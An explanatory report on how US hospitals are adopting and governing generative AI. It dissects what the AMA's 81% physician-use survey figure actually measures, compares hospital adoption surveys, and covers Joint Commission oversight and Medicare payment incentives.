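# How US hospitals are deploying and overseeing generative AI after the AMA's 81% survey finding

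## Background: hospitals, their accreditor and the arrival of generative AI

Generative AI is software that produces new text or other content, such as a first draft of the note a doctor writes after seeing a patient. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) judged that US hospitals have adopted it even faster than they adopted the electronic health record (EHR), the software that holds patients' charts. EHRs spread between 2011 and 2014 with the support of large federal incentives. In March 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) reported that 81% of the physicians it surveyed use AI professionally, which raised the question of how hospitals were responding.

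The American Medical Association (AMA) represents physicians in policy debates. It describes itself as the only medical association that convenes more than 190 state and specialty societies in *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, the press release that reported the 81% figure. The AMA doesn't inspect hospitals or buy their software, so its survey is direct evidence about doctors but only indirect evidence about hospitals.

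Hospitals were using AI well before generative AI arrived, but it was mostly predictive AI, which finds patterns in data and outputs a score or a risk. A typical example is a sepsis model, which estimates from an inpatient's chart how likely the patient is to be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The typical generative example is the ambient AI scribe, which records the conversation during a visit and drafts the note for the clinician to review and sign.

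Predictive and generative tools need different checks. A hospital can compare a predictive model's risk score with what later happened to the patient, but a drafted note has no single right answer, and an otherwise good note can contain an invented sentence. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, thought some of the skills hospitals built up by validating predictive models would probably carry over to generative ones, but described the science of ensuring that generative tools are safe and effective as still emerging.

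### Who chooses the software

Executives formally decide which AI tools to buy, and they often sit above any single hospital, because about 71% of hospitals belong to a multi-hospital health system, according to the 2025 American Hospital Association survey that Richwine and colleagues analysed. *Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI* describes how one nonacademic health system bought an AI scribe. The team set its criteria in advance, tested vendors in parallel and assessed them separately on technical and clinical grounds. A lesser-known vendor beat a prominent one, although the team had initially assumed that a well-established vendor would suit it best. The team suspected that health systems tend to buy whatever their peers have bought, but it didn't measure this.

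Hospital executives also decide which tools get a formal review. Healthcare Dive's *Can certification help solve healthcare’s AI governance gap?* (2026) is an interview with two executives of the Joint Commission, the body that accredits many US hospitals. One of them, William Walders, recalled being asked whether the AI in a hospital's laundry machines has to go through governance. Walders said that was up to the hospital, but would personally say no for laundry machines and probably yes for a CT scanner. Some hospitals have no committee to review tools, and Walders noted that in the smallest ones the chief operating officer sometimes also fixes the boiler.

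The EHR vendor has a good deal of influence without holding a vote. In 2024 Epic supplied the EHR at about 52% of hospitals, Oracle at 20% and Meditech at 16%, according to Everson and colleagues. A year later, hospitals on Epic were about 20 percentage points more likely to use generative AI than hospitals on other systems, even after Richwine and colleagues adjusted for size, ownership, operating margin and several other things. (This is a snapshot from one survey, so Epic's customers may simply be keener on AI in ways that the adjustment misses.)

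Hospitals rely most on their EHR vendor for AI tools that work inside the patient chart. Among hospitals that use AI to write patient-portal messages, 77% got it solely from their EHR vendor. Among those with patient-facing chatbots, which can run without much access to the chart, 83% got them solely from other sources. The overall market for generative tools looks fairly open. Of the hospitals that use generative AI, 85% had a tool from a third-party developer, 61% had one from their EHR vendor, and 29% had developed one themselves, though they probably adapted a commercial model more often than they built their own.

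That balance may be shifting. In March 2026 Epic announced Agent Factory, a platform on which any member of a health system's staff can set up AI agents without writing code. *The VIBE-HI framework*, a paper on AI-written software in health care, treats this as a governance problem. Once the vendor manages the platform, a failure to understand what a tool does can occur in the purchasing office and affect the whole organisation at once, rather than being limited to one clinician as before.

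Physicians can also reach AI tools on their own through a web browser. *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists* (Bagla, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the 70 clinicians who look after inpatients at one large academic hospital that had not endorsed any AI tool. Of the 54 who answered, 36 were using AI in their clinical work. Most of those used OpenEvidence, a service that answers medical questions from published literature and is free to verified US clinicians. They used it to list possible diagnoses and treatment options, though mostly in under a quarter of cases. The survey was small and covered a single site, but it shows that AI can be in daily use in a hospital whose executives have not installed any.

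Physicians seem uneasy about using AI tools that their institution has not provided. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026; the AMA prefers "augmented" to "artificial"), 71% were somewhat or very concerned about patient privacy when using such tools, compared with 42% for tools that their institution had provided.

### How hospitals get paid

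Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, pays most hospitals a predetermined rate for each inpatient stay, whatever the stay costs. MedPAC's *Hospital Acute Inpatient Services Payment System* (2024, rates revised November 2025), a guide from the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, describes the method. For fiscal year 2026, the base rate is $6,753 for operating costs plus $524 for capital. Medicare adjusts both amounts for local wages, assigns the stay to one of 772 diagnosis groups, and multiplies by that group's weight, which reflects how costly such patients usually are. Some hospitals receive additional payments, for instance for training residents or treating many low-income patients.

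The diagnosis group depends on the main problem, any procedures, and up to 24 secondary diagnoses. Most groups come in two or three versions, and a secondary diagnosis that counts as a complication or comorbidity can move the stay into a version with a higher payment weight. For example, ignoring other adjustments, a hospital would get $7,277 for a stay with a hypothetical weight of 1.0. If the chart supported one additional serious diagnosis and the weight rose to 1.5, the hospital would get about $10,900 for what may have been the same care.

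Medicare doesn't pay a hospital more for an inpatient stay when a tool saves the doctor ten minutes on the note, but it might if the tool finds an unrecorded diagnosis. This gives hospitals a financial reason to care how software changes the chart, whether or not the added diagnosis is accurate. The incentive is much weaker at the roughly 1,350 small rural hospitals with "critical access" status, because Medicare reimburses them for their reasonable costs.

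Private insurers instead negotiate prices with each hospital or health system, usually in contracts that run for several years. *Hospital Prices Have Risen Much Faster for Private Insurance Than Medicare* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, puts the average private price for hospital services at nearly double Medicare's. The gap has widened, with private prices rising 30% between April 2019 and April 2026 and Medicare's rising 21%. Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that deliver Medicare benefits, covered 54% of eligible people in 2025. There is some evidence that they pay hospitals close to the traditional Medicare rate.

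### The Joint Commission, Medicare and CHAI

A hospital can't collect any of that Medicare money until it shows that it meets federal health and safety rules, called the Conditions of Participation. A state agency can inspect the hospital on the federal government's behalf, or the hospital can earn accreditation from a private organisation approved by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. CMS "deems" a hospital with this accreditation to have met the federal rules.

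The Joint Commission, an independent nonprofit founded in 1951, is the oldest and largest of these private accreditors. By its own count, it evaluates more than 23,000 healthcare organisations and programmes (The Joint Commission, 2025). In *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Application From The Joint Commission* (2025), CMS renewed its approval of the hospital programme for the five years to July 2030. The Joint Commission's inspectors must return to hospitals unannounced at least every 36 months. CMS keeps some check on the results by investigating complaints and re-inspecting a random sample of hospitals. According to The Joint Commission's *Federal Deemed Status Fact Sheet*, at least one agency in every state also relies on its programmes in licensing decisions, most often by accepting its inspection in place of the state's own.

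Joint Commission accreditation is formally voluntary, but a hospital that has chosen it depends on meeting a private body's standards for much of its revenue, and those standards can go further than the law. During the 2025 renewal, commenters complained to CMS that the Joint Commission was demanding things the federally adopted fire code did not, such as a particular kind of latch on the doors of rooms that hold combustible materials. CMS answered that the Joint Commission may exceed the federal baseline. By the same reasoning, the Joint Commission could presumably add a requirement about AI to its accreditation standards without waiting for Congress or CMS to write one.

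The Joint Commission has so far taken milder steps. In June 2025 it formed a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit that clinicians founded to build agreement on the responsible use of AI in health care. CHAI then had 3,000 member organisations, including health systems, patient advocates, technology companies and start-ups, so some firms that sell AI belong to the coalition that helps write the guidance on using it. In September 2025 the two bodies published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. The guidance defines health AI tools to include both predictive and generative tools, and it covers billing, coding and requests for insurers' prior approval as well as diagnosis.

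A certification of the same name followed in June 2026. Unlike accreditation, which covers a whole hospital and can make it eligible for Medicare, the certification is optional and recognises how an organisation manages its AI. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* notes that applicants do not need to be accredited. The fact sheet lists two procedures for which Joint Commission certification makes a hospital eligible for reimbursement, one involving implanted heart pumps and the other a type of lung surgery, but it does not list AI.

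An analysis in the National Law Review predicted that the voluntary guidance would probably inform future accreditation, which would give hospitals a reason to prepare now. But the Joint Commission has recently been cutting its accreditation requirements overall. According to the law firm Katten, it reduced its standards from 1,551 to 774, effective January 2026, to ease the administrative burden on hospitals. A new set of AI requirements would fit poorly with that goal.

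### The HIT Consultant article

On 31 July 2026 the trade outlet HIT Consultant published *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold*, an analysis of how hospitals were responding to the AMA's figure. In it, Komal Garewal, who used to run operations at a healthcare crowdfunding platform, argues that health systems are buying AI faster than they are building the governance and training to use it safely.

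Garewal sees real progress in three areas: ambient scribes, tools that draft replies to patients' portal messages, and billing. Garewal concedes that controlled research on scribes shows smaller savings than the headline totals. Portal message volume has grown steeply since 2020, and billing is "the clearest commercial case". But Garewal also cites a Deloitte survey in which about 30% of health systems ran generative AI at scale in select areas and 2% ran it across the whole enterprise, and offers four constraints to explain why so few have gone further.

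The first constraint is data privacy, and the article's evidence is that 86% of the AMA's respondents called privacy assurances important. This shows what would make a physician more comfortable adopting a tool, not what stalled a hospital's rollout, but the article treats the two as the same. The second is "regulatory and accreditation pressure", but the article's example is the Joint Commission's certification, which is neither regulation nor accreditation. Garewal adds that the certification's voluntary status has an obvious impact on adoption, but doesn't say whether it helps or hinders.

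The third, accuracy, has better support. Garewal cites a test of six commercial models whose drafts often contained errors and left out relevant follow-up questions. One of the researchers said that heavy editing can take longer than writing from scratch.

The fourth constraint combines physicians' wish to be involved with their fear of losing skills. The article's numbers are correct but leave out detail. In the American Medical Association report, the 85% who want a say consist of 55% who would like to be consulted and 30% who want responsibility for implementation. The 88% who worry about skills include those who are only "mildly" concerned. Far more physicians were very or somewhat concerned about today's students and residents (70%) than about themselves (28%).

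For evidence on training, Garewal relies on an Incredible Health survey of 2,240 nurses. Even among nurses whose employers had trained them well in AI, only 24% saved more than an hour a day, compared with 16% of those without training. Garewal attributes the difference to training. That may be right, but hospitals that train their nurses well probably also buy better tools and staff their wards better, and the survey can't separate these effects.

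The same part of the article has a sentence praising Keuka College for its "important role" in preparing healthcare professionals. It gives no evidence, and nothing around it concerns the college, so it reads like promotion. A bigger reason for caution is that the article is a secondary synthesis. Garewal collected no data, and the borrowed figures come from surveys in which physicians, nurses, finance chiefs and health system executives answered different questions. Each figure has to be traced to its source before it can be used as evidence, beginning with the 81%.

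## What the AMA's 81% figure measures

The AMA's 81% figure combines the 72% of surveyed physicians who named at least one way they use AI in their practice with another 9% who weren't sure which AI uses their practice offers. The remaining 19% reported no use. The 72% figure is therefore the better estimate of how many of these doctors knowingly use AI. Both figures count physicians, so they don't show how many hospitals have installed AI.

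### Who answered the survey

The AMA surveyed 1,692 physicians from 15 January to 2 February 2026. They had a median of 20 years in practice after training and spent a median of 35 hours a week on direct patient care. All the results are self-reported.

In the American Medical Association report, 24% of respondents, or roughly 400 physicians, gave a hospital as their practice setting. Another 38% worked in group practices, 11% in solo practices and 9% in medical schools, while 17% worked somewhere else or didn't specify. Some group practices belong to health systems, so the 24% probably understates how many respondents use software that a hospital or its parent organisation chose. But the AMA asked physicians to answer for their primary practice environment, so a surgeon who operates in a hospital but is based in a clinic may have described the clinic. The report has no separate adoption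 figure for physicians in hospitals.

The AMA included some partial responses in 2026, after using only complete ones in earlier years. Fierce Healthcare noted that participants could now skip questions. Of the 1,692 participants, 1,342 answered the question about AI use. If none of the other 350 used AI, the share of all participants naming a use would be 57% rather than 72%. If they all did, it would be 78%. Neither extreme is likely, though doctors who don't finish a survey about AI may well be less keen on AI than those who do.

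Sampling error is a smaller worry, at about 2.4 percentage points either way for a random sample of 1,342. The 2026 report gives no response rate, so it's hard to tell how close the AMA came to a random sample. For the 2023 survey, the AMA drew its sample from its own data file on US physicians (AMA, *Physician sentiments around the use of AI in heath care*, 2023).

TechTarget's *Data privacy, AI safety assurances key to physician adoption of AI* gives the sample as 2,051 physicians and the share using AI as 72%. The 72% is the share who named a use, but the 2,051 doesn't appear in the AMA's report, press release or news article. The AMA may have started with 2,051 physicians and dropped 359, since it kept only those who met its eligibility criteria and answered enough questions. TechTarget may instead have worked from an earlier draft. Both explanations are guesses, but the discrepancy probably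 doesn't matter much, because TechTarget's shares for individual uses match the AMA's.

### How 72% became 81%

The AMA showed physicians a list of 17 AI uses and asked which ones they "currently incorporate" into their practice. They could tick any number of uses, choose "none of the above", or say they were uncertain. If a physician ticked at least one named use, the AMA calls that "explicit AI use".

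In its notes on method, the AMA says that it reports the uncertain answers separately, as a measure of awareness. The chart shows them separately, but the large figure beside it includes them, under the label "any awareness or use". The report's summary page omits that label and says that more than 80% of respondents "currently use AI in a professional context". The AMA press release also says that 81% use AI in their practices, and O'Reilly (2026), in *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*, an article for the AMA's news service, calls the figure a "use rate".

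The broader figure includes doctors who can't say which AI tools their practice offers. Some of them may well be using AI without knowing it, especially now that AI features arrive inside software they already have, but others may work at practices that offer no AI. The AMA can't tell these doctors apart, so it can't count all of them as users. If everyone else answered accurately, between 72% and 81% of respondents were users.

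Some coverage claimed more than the AMA reported. *Physicians' AI use doubles in 3 years*, from Becker's Physician Leadership, opens with more than four in five physicians "regularly using" AI, then a few lines later gives the 81% as "awareness or use". The AMA didn't report how often physicians use AI at work. It did report that 77% use it in their personal lives at least once a week, which may be where "regularly" came from.

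### The trend since 2023

The AMA's headline comparison shows a rise from 38% in 2023 to 81% in 2026, or 43 points. But the 2023 survey had no "uncertain" option, so the 38% includes only physicians who named a use. The share of physicians who named a use rose from 38% to 72%, or 34 points.

| Answer | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named at least one AI use | 38% | 48% | 72% |
| Uncertain which uses the practice offers | not offered | 18% | 9% |
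| Reported no use | 62% | 34% | 19% |
| AMA's headline figure | 38% | 66% | 81% |

The headline figure overstates the rise since 2023 but understates the rise since 2024. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of physicians naming a use rose by 24 points, while the headline figure rose by only 15 because the uncertain group shrank by half. Some of those 24 points may come from doctors who already had AI in 2024 and have since learned to recognise it. The AMA warns that changes between years may partly reflect better awareness.

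The AMA had already combined the two groups in 2025, with less warning to readers. *Opportunities & Tensions* (Lozovatsky, 2025), a slide deck for the AMA, presented the 66% as physicians who said they used AI for at least one of the 15 purposes then on the list. According to the 2026 report's breakdown, only 48% had named one. The AMA's *2 in 3 physicians are using health AI* called the 66% a usage rate, up 78% from 2023. Counting only physicians who named a use, the increase was about 26%.

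The same slides show that physicians' self-reports of AI use were unreliable in 2024. When the AMA asked physicians that year whether they used AI tools for clinical work, 32% were certain that they did, 26% were certain that they didn't, and 42% were unsure to some degree. For administrative tools, 54% were unsure. It is hard to measure AI use by surveying doctors who can't tell whether they are using it, and reported use can change because they interpret the question differently, even if their practice stays the same.

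Even the 34-point rise isn't a strict comparison. The 2023 survey had no "uncertain" option, so physicians who were unsure had to guess at a use or tick "none of the above". Some of the 62% who reported no use would probably have chosen "uncertain" if they could. If 18% of all respondents had chosen it, as in 2024, the 2023 headline figure would have been 56%, and the rise to 81% would have been 25 points. The AMA also lengthened the list from 15 uses to 17, adding patient-facing clinical chatbots and virtual patient simulations for training. These additions probably raised the figure only slightly, if at all, since neither is among the seven leading uses. The change in how the AMA handled partial responses could have moved the figure in either direction.

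The increase is still real. A rise of 24 points in a little over a year is much too large for two extra options on the survey's list to explain, and the leading uses all grew.

A survey by Doximity, an online network for doctors, offers a rough check on the AMA's figures. It covered 3,151 US physicians in 15 specialties, some surveyed in spring 2025 and the rest between November 2025 and January 2026. Pennic (2026) reports that daily use of AI rose from 47% to 63% over that time. The 63% may be the share using AI at all, since the highest adoption rate Pennic gives for any specialty is 64%, among neurologists. If so, the comparable AMA figure is 72%, which is somewhat higher, perhaps because the AMA's list of 17 examples reminds doctors of uses they would otherwise forget to mention. Doximity also reports a figure of 94%, which combines physicians who use AI with those who are only interested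 in using it.

An earlier 72% figure is easy to confuse with the 2026 result. Robeznieks (2025), in *Ready for health AI?*, reported that 72% of employed physicians and 64% of those in private practice used AI. These figures were published months before the 2026 survey began. Both are far above the 48% who named a use in 2024, so they almost certainly include uncertain physicians too.

### What physicians use AI for

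The most common use in 2026 was summarising medical research and standards of care. It had been one of the rarer ones in 2023.

| AI use | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | 6% | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 14% | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, medical charts or visit notes | 13% | 21% | 28% |
| Chart summaries | 8% | 12% | 28% |
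| Draft replies to patient portal messages | 5% | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 11% | 14% | 18% |
| Assistive diagnosis | 11% | 12% | 17% |

These are shares of everyone who answered the question, including physicians who use no AI, and a physician can appear in several rows. No single use comes close to 81%. Even research summaries were named by only about 54% of the physicians who named any use. The categories are broad, and a doctor with an ambient scribe could reasonably tick progress notes, visit notes, or both, so the table doesn't show how many physicians have a scribe. The 28% for "billing codes, medical charts or visit notes" also doesn't show how many use AI to choose billing codes.

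The list mixes generative and predictive AI as well. Drafting and summarising are generative, but the AMA also asked about tools that predict health risks, and "assistive diagnosis" could cover anything from a chatbot to software that flags a suspicious spot on a scan. The AMA doesn't report a separate total for generative AI, so even the 72% figure covers AI in general.

The AMA also found that the average number of uses per physician doubled, from 1.1 in 2023 to 2.3 in 2026. Nearly all of this increase comes from more physicians using AI at all, though the AMA presented it as physicians taking up a broader range of applications. The average counts non-users as zeros. The 2023 shares for all 15 uses add up to 114%, or 1.14 uses per respondent, which matches the AMA's 1.1 only if non-users are included. The 2026 average seems to work the same way, because the seven uses in the table alone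 come to about 2.5 per user, more than the reported 2.3. Dividing each average by the share of physicians who named a use gives about 3.0 uses per user in 2023 and 3.2 in 2026.

Physicians expected rapid growth to continue through 2026. Among those who considered research summaries relevant to their work, 70% already used AI for them or expected to within the year. Such forecasts have been too high before. In Lozovatsky's slides from the 2024 survey, 57% of physicians already used AI translation or expected to within a year, but by January 2026 only 18% were using it. The AMA may have asked the 2024 question only of physicians who found the tool relevant, as it did in 2026. That would explain some of the gap but probably not all, since about two-thirds of physicians considered AI translation relevant in 2023.

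### Physicians who use AI that their hospital hasn't installed

A doctor can count as an explicit user on the AMA's survey even if their hospital has deployed no AI tools. For example, a doctor might open OpenEvidence on a phone, ask which blood thinner is safest for someone with failing kidneys, and read a summary of the published evidence. On the survey, this doctor would tick "research summaries".

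Doctors can use some AI tools without their hospital buying anything. Bagla and colleagues describe AI tools as widely and freely available for clinical use. OpenEvidence, for example, earns money from advertisements, many of them from drug companies. The Miami Herald describes doctors' use of OpenEvidence as a way around hospital technology departments and an example of "shadow AI", meaning tools staff use without their employer's knowledge or oversight.

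OpenEvidence grew from 355 monthly active users in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. The article describes a study, published in JAMA in October 2026, of usage records from about 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners. About 52% of their questions concerned clinical decisions, particularly treatment. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) adds that 556,200 of the clinicians in the study were physicians, and that three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence.

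Usage records don't depend on doctors' memories or on what they think counts as AI, so they are good evidence that the jump in AI research summaries that the AMA reported is real. They also suggest that the AMA's sample could understate use. Physicians within ten years of graduation used OpenEvidence about 2.5 times as much as their share of the workforce would predict, while half of the AMA's respondents had been in practice for 20 years or more. But user counts don't show how many users work at hospitals that have approved the app. Some health systems are now trying to bring OpenEvidence into their institutions, so the same search could count as hospital deployment at one hospital and shadow AI at another.

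OpenEvidence's own estimate, which O'Reilly passes on, is that 40% of US doctors use it daily. This is difficult to reconcile with the AMA's survey, where 39% used AI for research summaries at all. The two figures would fit only if practically everyone in that 39% used OpenEvidence every day, or if many daily users had put their searches under some other heading, such as assistive diagnosis. The company's estimate is probably too high, at least for the start of 2026. (O'Reilly also mentions that the JAMA Network, the AMA's family of journals, has an agreement to supply OpenEvidence with content.)

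The AMA doesn't report how many physicians use AI only for research summaries. But 72% named some use and 39% named research summaries, so the share who use AI for something other than research summaries is between 33% and 72%. Those other uses are more likely to involve a tool that the hospital or practice supplies, because a program that drafts portal replies, for example, works best with access to the chart. A doctor can still paste text into a public chatbot and ask for a draft, though.

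Part of the confusion comes from the word "practice", which can mean either how a doctor works or the organisation they work for. The AMA's question seems to be about the doctor's own work. But in the chart of the answers, uncertain physicians are unsure what "their practice offers", and non-users have no AI uses "present in practice", which sounds more like an organisation. EMARKETER's *81% of doctors report AI use, but ‘deskilling’ is a top concern* (2026) took the organisational meaning and reported that 81% of physicians say their healthcare organisation uses AI. That reading doesn't fit the doctor with OpenEvidence on a phone, or an uncertain doctor whose practice turns out to have no AI.

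The AMA's survey can also miss generative AI that a hospital has deployed. A hospital's billing office might use it to draft appeals against denials, where few of the hospital's doctors would ever see it, and those doctors could all truthfully tick "none of the above". A hospital might also give AI scribes to 50 of its 500 physicians, in which case the other 450 could report no use. The survey can also suggest deployment where there is none, and the size of both errors is unknown. The AMA states in its notes on method that its adoption figure "does not independently verify organizational deployment".

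Garewal overlooks that caveat in writing that institutional adoption "has followed the same curve" as the rise from 38% to 81%. The AMA's data can't support this claim, because a free app can increase use among physicians while hospitals buy nothing. Garewal follows the claim with a single survey of health system executives. That survey covers only one point in time, so it can't show a trend, and its main figure combines systems that have AI with systems that only plan to get it. Garewal does later cite a trend, that the share of health systems exploring, piloting or implementing generative AI for billing rose 38 points in under two years, but that share includes systems that were only exploring the idea.

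## How many hospitals have deployed generative AI

In 2025, 77% of US hospitals used generative AI, according to the American Hospital Association (AHA) survey that Richwine and colleagues analysed. Figures from other 2025 and 2026 surveys range from 2% to 75%, largely because their definitions of adoption differ.

A hospital is at the planning stage with an AI scribe, for example, if it intends to get one but no clinician uses one yet. It is piloting the scribe if a limited group of clinicians is trying it, usually for a set period, and the hospital may still drop it. It is running the scribe somewhere once at least one department uses it routinely, and running it across the organisation once every clinician who could use it has access. Only routine use, in one department or more, is deployment in the ordinary sense.

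Survey questions often don't distinguish between these stages. Suppose a health system with ten hospitals is testing an AI scribe with 40 doctors at one of them. Depending on the survey, that pilot could count as ten hospitals using generative AI, as one health system using it, or as no deployment.

### What hospitals told the AHA

The American Hospital Association (AHA), a trade group, surveys hospital chief executives about information technology each year and asks that the person who knows most about the subject answer. Just over half of hospitals respond. Researchers at the federal health IT office and the University of Minnesota analysed the answers about AI and weighted them to represent all nonfederal acute care hospitals. The weights correct for characteristics such as size and ownership, but not for hospitals that skipped the survey because they had little technology to report.

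Everson and colleagues analyzed responses from 2,174 hospitals between April and September 2024. Of these, 31.5% used generative AI integrated with the EHR, and another 24.7% planned to within a year. About 7% expected to start within five years, 32% had no plans, and 5% didn't know.

In its 2025 survey, conducted between April and October, the AHA also asked about generative AI outside the EHR. Of the 2,203 hospitals that Richwine and colleagues analysed, 61% used it inside the EHR, 68% used it outside, and 77% did at least one, so about 52% did both, 16% used it only outside and 9% only inside.

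The share of hospitals using generative AI inside the EHR nearly doubled in one year, from 31.5% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. Richwine and colleagues describe the 77% as more than double the 2024 rate and far above what hospitals had projected, but the 2024 rate left out tools that run outside the EHR, so the fair comparison is with the 61%. Hospitals' plans also look quite accurate on that basis, since 56% in 2024 either used generative AI inside the EHR or planned to within a year.

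Scribes account for most of the 77%, since 73% of hospitals used them. Far fewer hospitals used generative AI to suggest billing codes (45%), write portal messages (42%), write discharge summaries (34%), summarise charts for nurses changing shift (33%) or run chatbots for patients (32%). Hospitals with at least one generative use had about four of the eight on the AHA's list.

These survey results don't show how many clinicians have the tools. The AHA let hospitals answer yes, no with plans for the next year, no without such plans, or don't know, so a hospital still running a pilot could truthfully answer yes. The 2024 question was looser because it asked about the "hospital or health system", so ten hospitals in one system could all have answered yes because of a single pilot. The 77% figure for hospitals is close to the 72% of physicians who named an AI use in the AMA's survey, but one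 hospital's yes might cover 40 doctors or 4,000.

The American Hospital Association (2026) has since begun to separate pilots from routine use, with follow-up questions in its 2026 questionnaire about whether hospitals routinely use six particular tools. Four of the tools make predictions or read scans, such as algorithms for sepsis and for bleeding in the brain. The other two are ambient AI that writes discharge summaries and an AI-driven billing system. The list omits scribes that draft ordinary visit notes, so the 2026 results, which don't appear to be out yet, won't show how many hospitals have taken those scribes past the pilot stage.

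### What executives told consultants and vendors

The other surveys are much smaller, and most come from firms that sell something in this market.

Eliciting Insights, a research firm that advises companies on selling their products, polled executives at 120 US health systems. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026), 75% were using at least one AI application, up from 59% in 2025. Garewal gives the same 75% as the share that have implemented AI or plan to. The difference may not matter much, because 68% had adopted AI note-taking. The share using any AI should therefore lie between 68% and 75%, unless the 68% also includes plans. The 75% also covers predictive tools, such as software that forecasts denials.

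The same survey suggests that health systems are adding AI tools quickly. *Where AI Adoption Is Growing for Health Systems* (Asser, 2026) reports that the share with three or more tools rose from 30% to half in a year.

Garewal's figures for deployment at scale, about 30% in select areas and 2% across the whole enterprise, come from the consulting firm Deloitte's *2026 global health care outlook*. Deloitte surveyed 180 senior executives of large health systems in August and September 2025, so the 2% is about four executives. Garewal's article is about US hospitals, but the executives came from six countries, including Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom. Deloitte says the 30% figure holds for the US as well as for the other countries.

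Deloitte's separate US outlook has similar results, though it includes insurers. MedCity News reports that a third of organisations were using AI at scale, 49% were still experimenting, and 18% had not adopted it.

The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed US healthcare leaders in the fourth quarter of 2025. *Generative AI in healthcare* reports that half said their organisation had implemented generative AI. These leaders work for insurers and technology firms as well as care providers, so the 50% isn't a hospital figure. Technology firms were ahead, and insurers were below 50%. The closest available figure for hospitals is the 54% of respondents from care providers who said their organisation had implemented generative AI for clinical productivity.

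McKinsey also reports that more than 80% of organisations had released their first generative AI tool to users. Its 50% implementation figure is lower, probably because respondents took "implemented" to mean more than having one live tool. The 80% figure is more comparable to the AHA's 77%.

McKinsey's 50% was up from 47% a year earlier and 25% in late 2023. The three-point rise is too small to mean much because the late 2024 survey, in McKinsey's *Generative AI in healthcare* (2025), had 150 respondents, which gives a sampling error of about eight points either way.

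Qventus, which sells AI software to hospitals, surveyed just over 60 senior technology leaders for *Beyond the Pilot* (2026). Fierce Healthcare's *Reliance on EHR vendors' tech roadmap slows down AI progress* (2026) reports that 42% were actively deploying AI across several uses, and nearly a quarter were running pilots in limited areas. Only 4%, or two or three respondents, had scaled AI and could measure the results. This is a stricter standard than Deloitte's, since a hospital could use an AI scribe everywhere and still be unable to measure the results.

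A survey of 43 health systems by Eric Poon of Duke Health and colleagues is at the other extreme. All 43 reported "adoption activities" for AI-drafted notes, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI use case all health systems are adopting*. That phrase could presumably include pilots, so it doesn't show that all 43 had deployed a scribe. The systems are also unusually large, with a combined 856 hospitals, or about 20 each, according to Scottsdale Institute's *Study Reveals Rapid Adoption of Generative AI for Clinical Documentation*.

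| Survey | When | Who answered | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHA, in Everson and colleagues | April–September 2024 | 2,174 US hospitals | Using generative AI inside the EHR | 31.5% |
| AHA, in Richwine and colleagues | April–October 2025 | 2,203 US hospitals | Using generative AI inside the EHR | 61% |
| AHA, in Richwine and colleagues | April–October 2025 | 2,203 US hospitals | Using any generative AI | 77% |
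| Eliciting Insights, in Fierce Healthcare | Published March 2026 | 120 US health systems | Using (or perhaps planning) any AI | 75% |
| Deloitte | August–September 2025 | 180 executives, six countries | Generative AI at scale in select areas | About 30% |
| Deloitte | August–September 2025 | 180 executives, six countries | AI across the whole enterprise | 2% |
| McKinsey | October–December 2025 | US leaders, including insurers and technology firms | Generative AI "implemented" | 50% |
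| Qventus, in Fierce Healthcare | Published April 2026 | Just over 60 US technology leaders | AI scaled, with measured results | 4% |

The figures differ mostly because the surveys measure different stages of adoption. Deloitte's respondents all worked for large health systems, and in the AHA data adoption is higher at large hospitals and those in health systems. If Deloitte had asked the AHA's question, the result would probably have been at least 77%. The two surveys are compatible because a health system can have an AI scribe in every hospital and still use generative AI only in "select areas".

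The AHA figures are the best guide to how many hospitals have started using generative AI. Deloitte's figures are weaker evidence, but they are the best available on how many have expanded its use. Together they suggest that by late 2025 about three-quarters of hospitals used generative AI somewhere, perhaps a third of large health systems ran it at scale in some areas, and almost none ran it everywhere. All these shares have probably risen since.

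### Which hospitals lag

Everson and colleagues found that small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to have generative AI in their EHR in 2024. It was in use at 27% of hospitals with fewer than 100 beds, compared with 42% of those with 400 or more. The rates were 25% for rural hospitals and 36% for urban ones, and 16% for independent hospitals and 39% for those in a health system. Among independent hospitals, 69% had no plans to start within a year or didn't know. Major teaching hospitals had the highest rate, at 54%.

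These gaps nearly vanished when Everson and colleagues compared hospitals with the same EHR vendor, similar experience with predictive AI and similar finances. An independent hospital was then only 2 percentage points less likely to be using generative AI or planning to within a year, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This suggests that small hospitals are at a disadvantage because they tend to lack things such as Epic's software or a team that has already installed predictive tools.

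Richwine and colleagues found that some of the gaps remained in 2025 after they adjusted for other factors. Hospitals in health systems were 16 percentage points more likely to use generative AI than independent ones, large hospitals were 9 points more likely than small ones, and hospitals with operating margins in the top fifth were 11 points more likely than the rest. Rural and critical access hospitals did not clearly lag after adjustment, which the researchers think is because scribes seem low-risk and don't need well-organised data. The 2025 analysis didn't adjust for experience with predictive AI, so the 16-point gap doesn't show that independent hospitals fell further behind.

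For-profit hospitals seem to have caught up quickly in using generative AI. Only 6.5% used it inside the EHR in 2024, but 51% planned to within a year. In 2025, they were about as likely as government hospitals to use it, after adjustment. They still used AI, predictive or generative, for about four fewer purposes than comparable government hospitals.

### Experience with predictive AI

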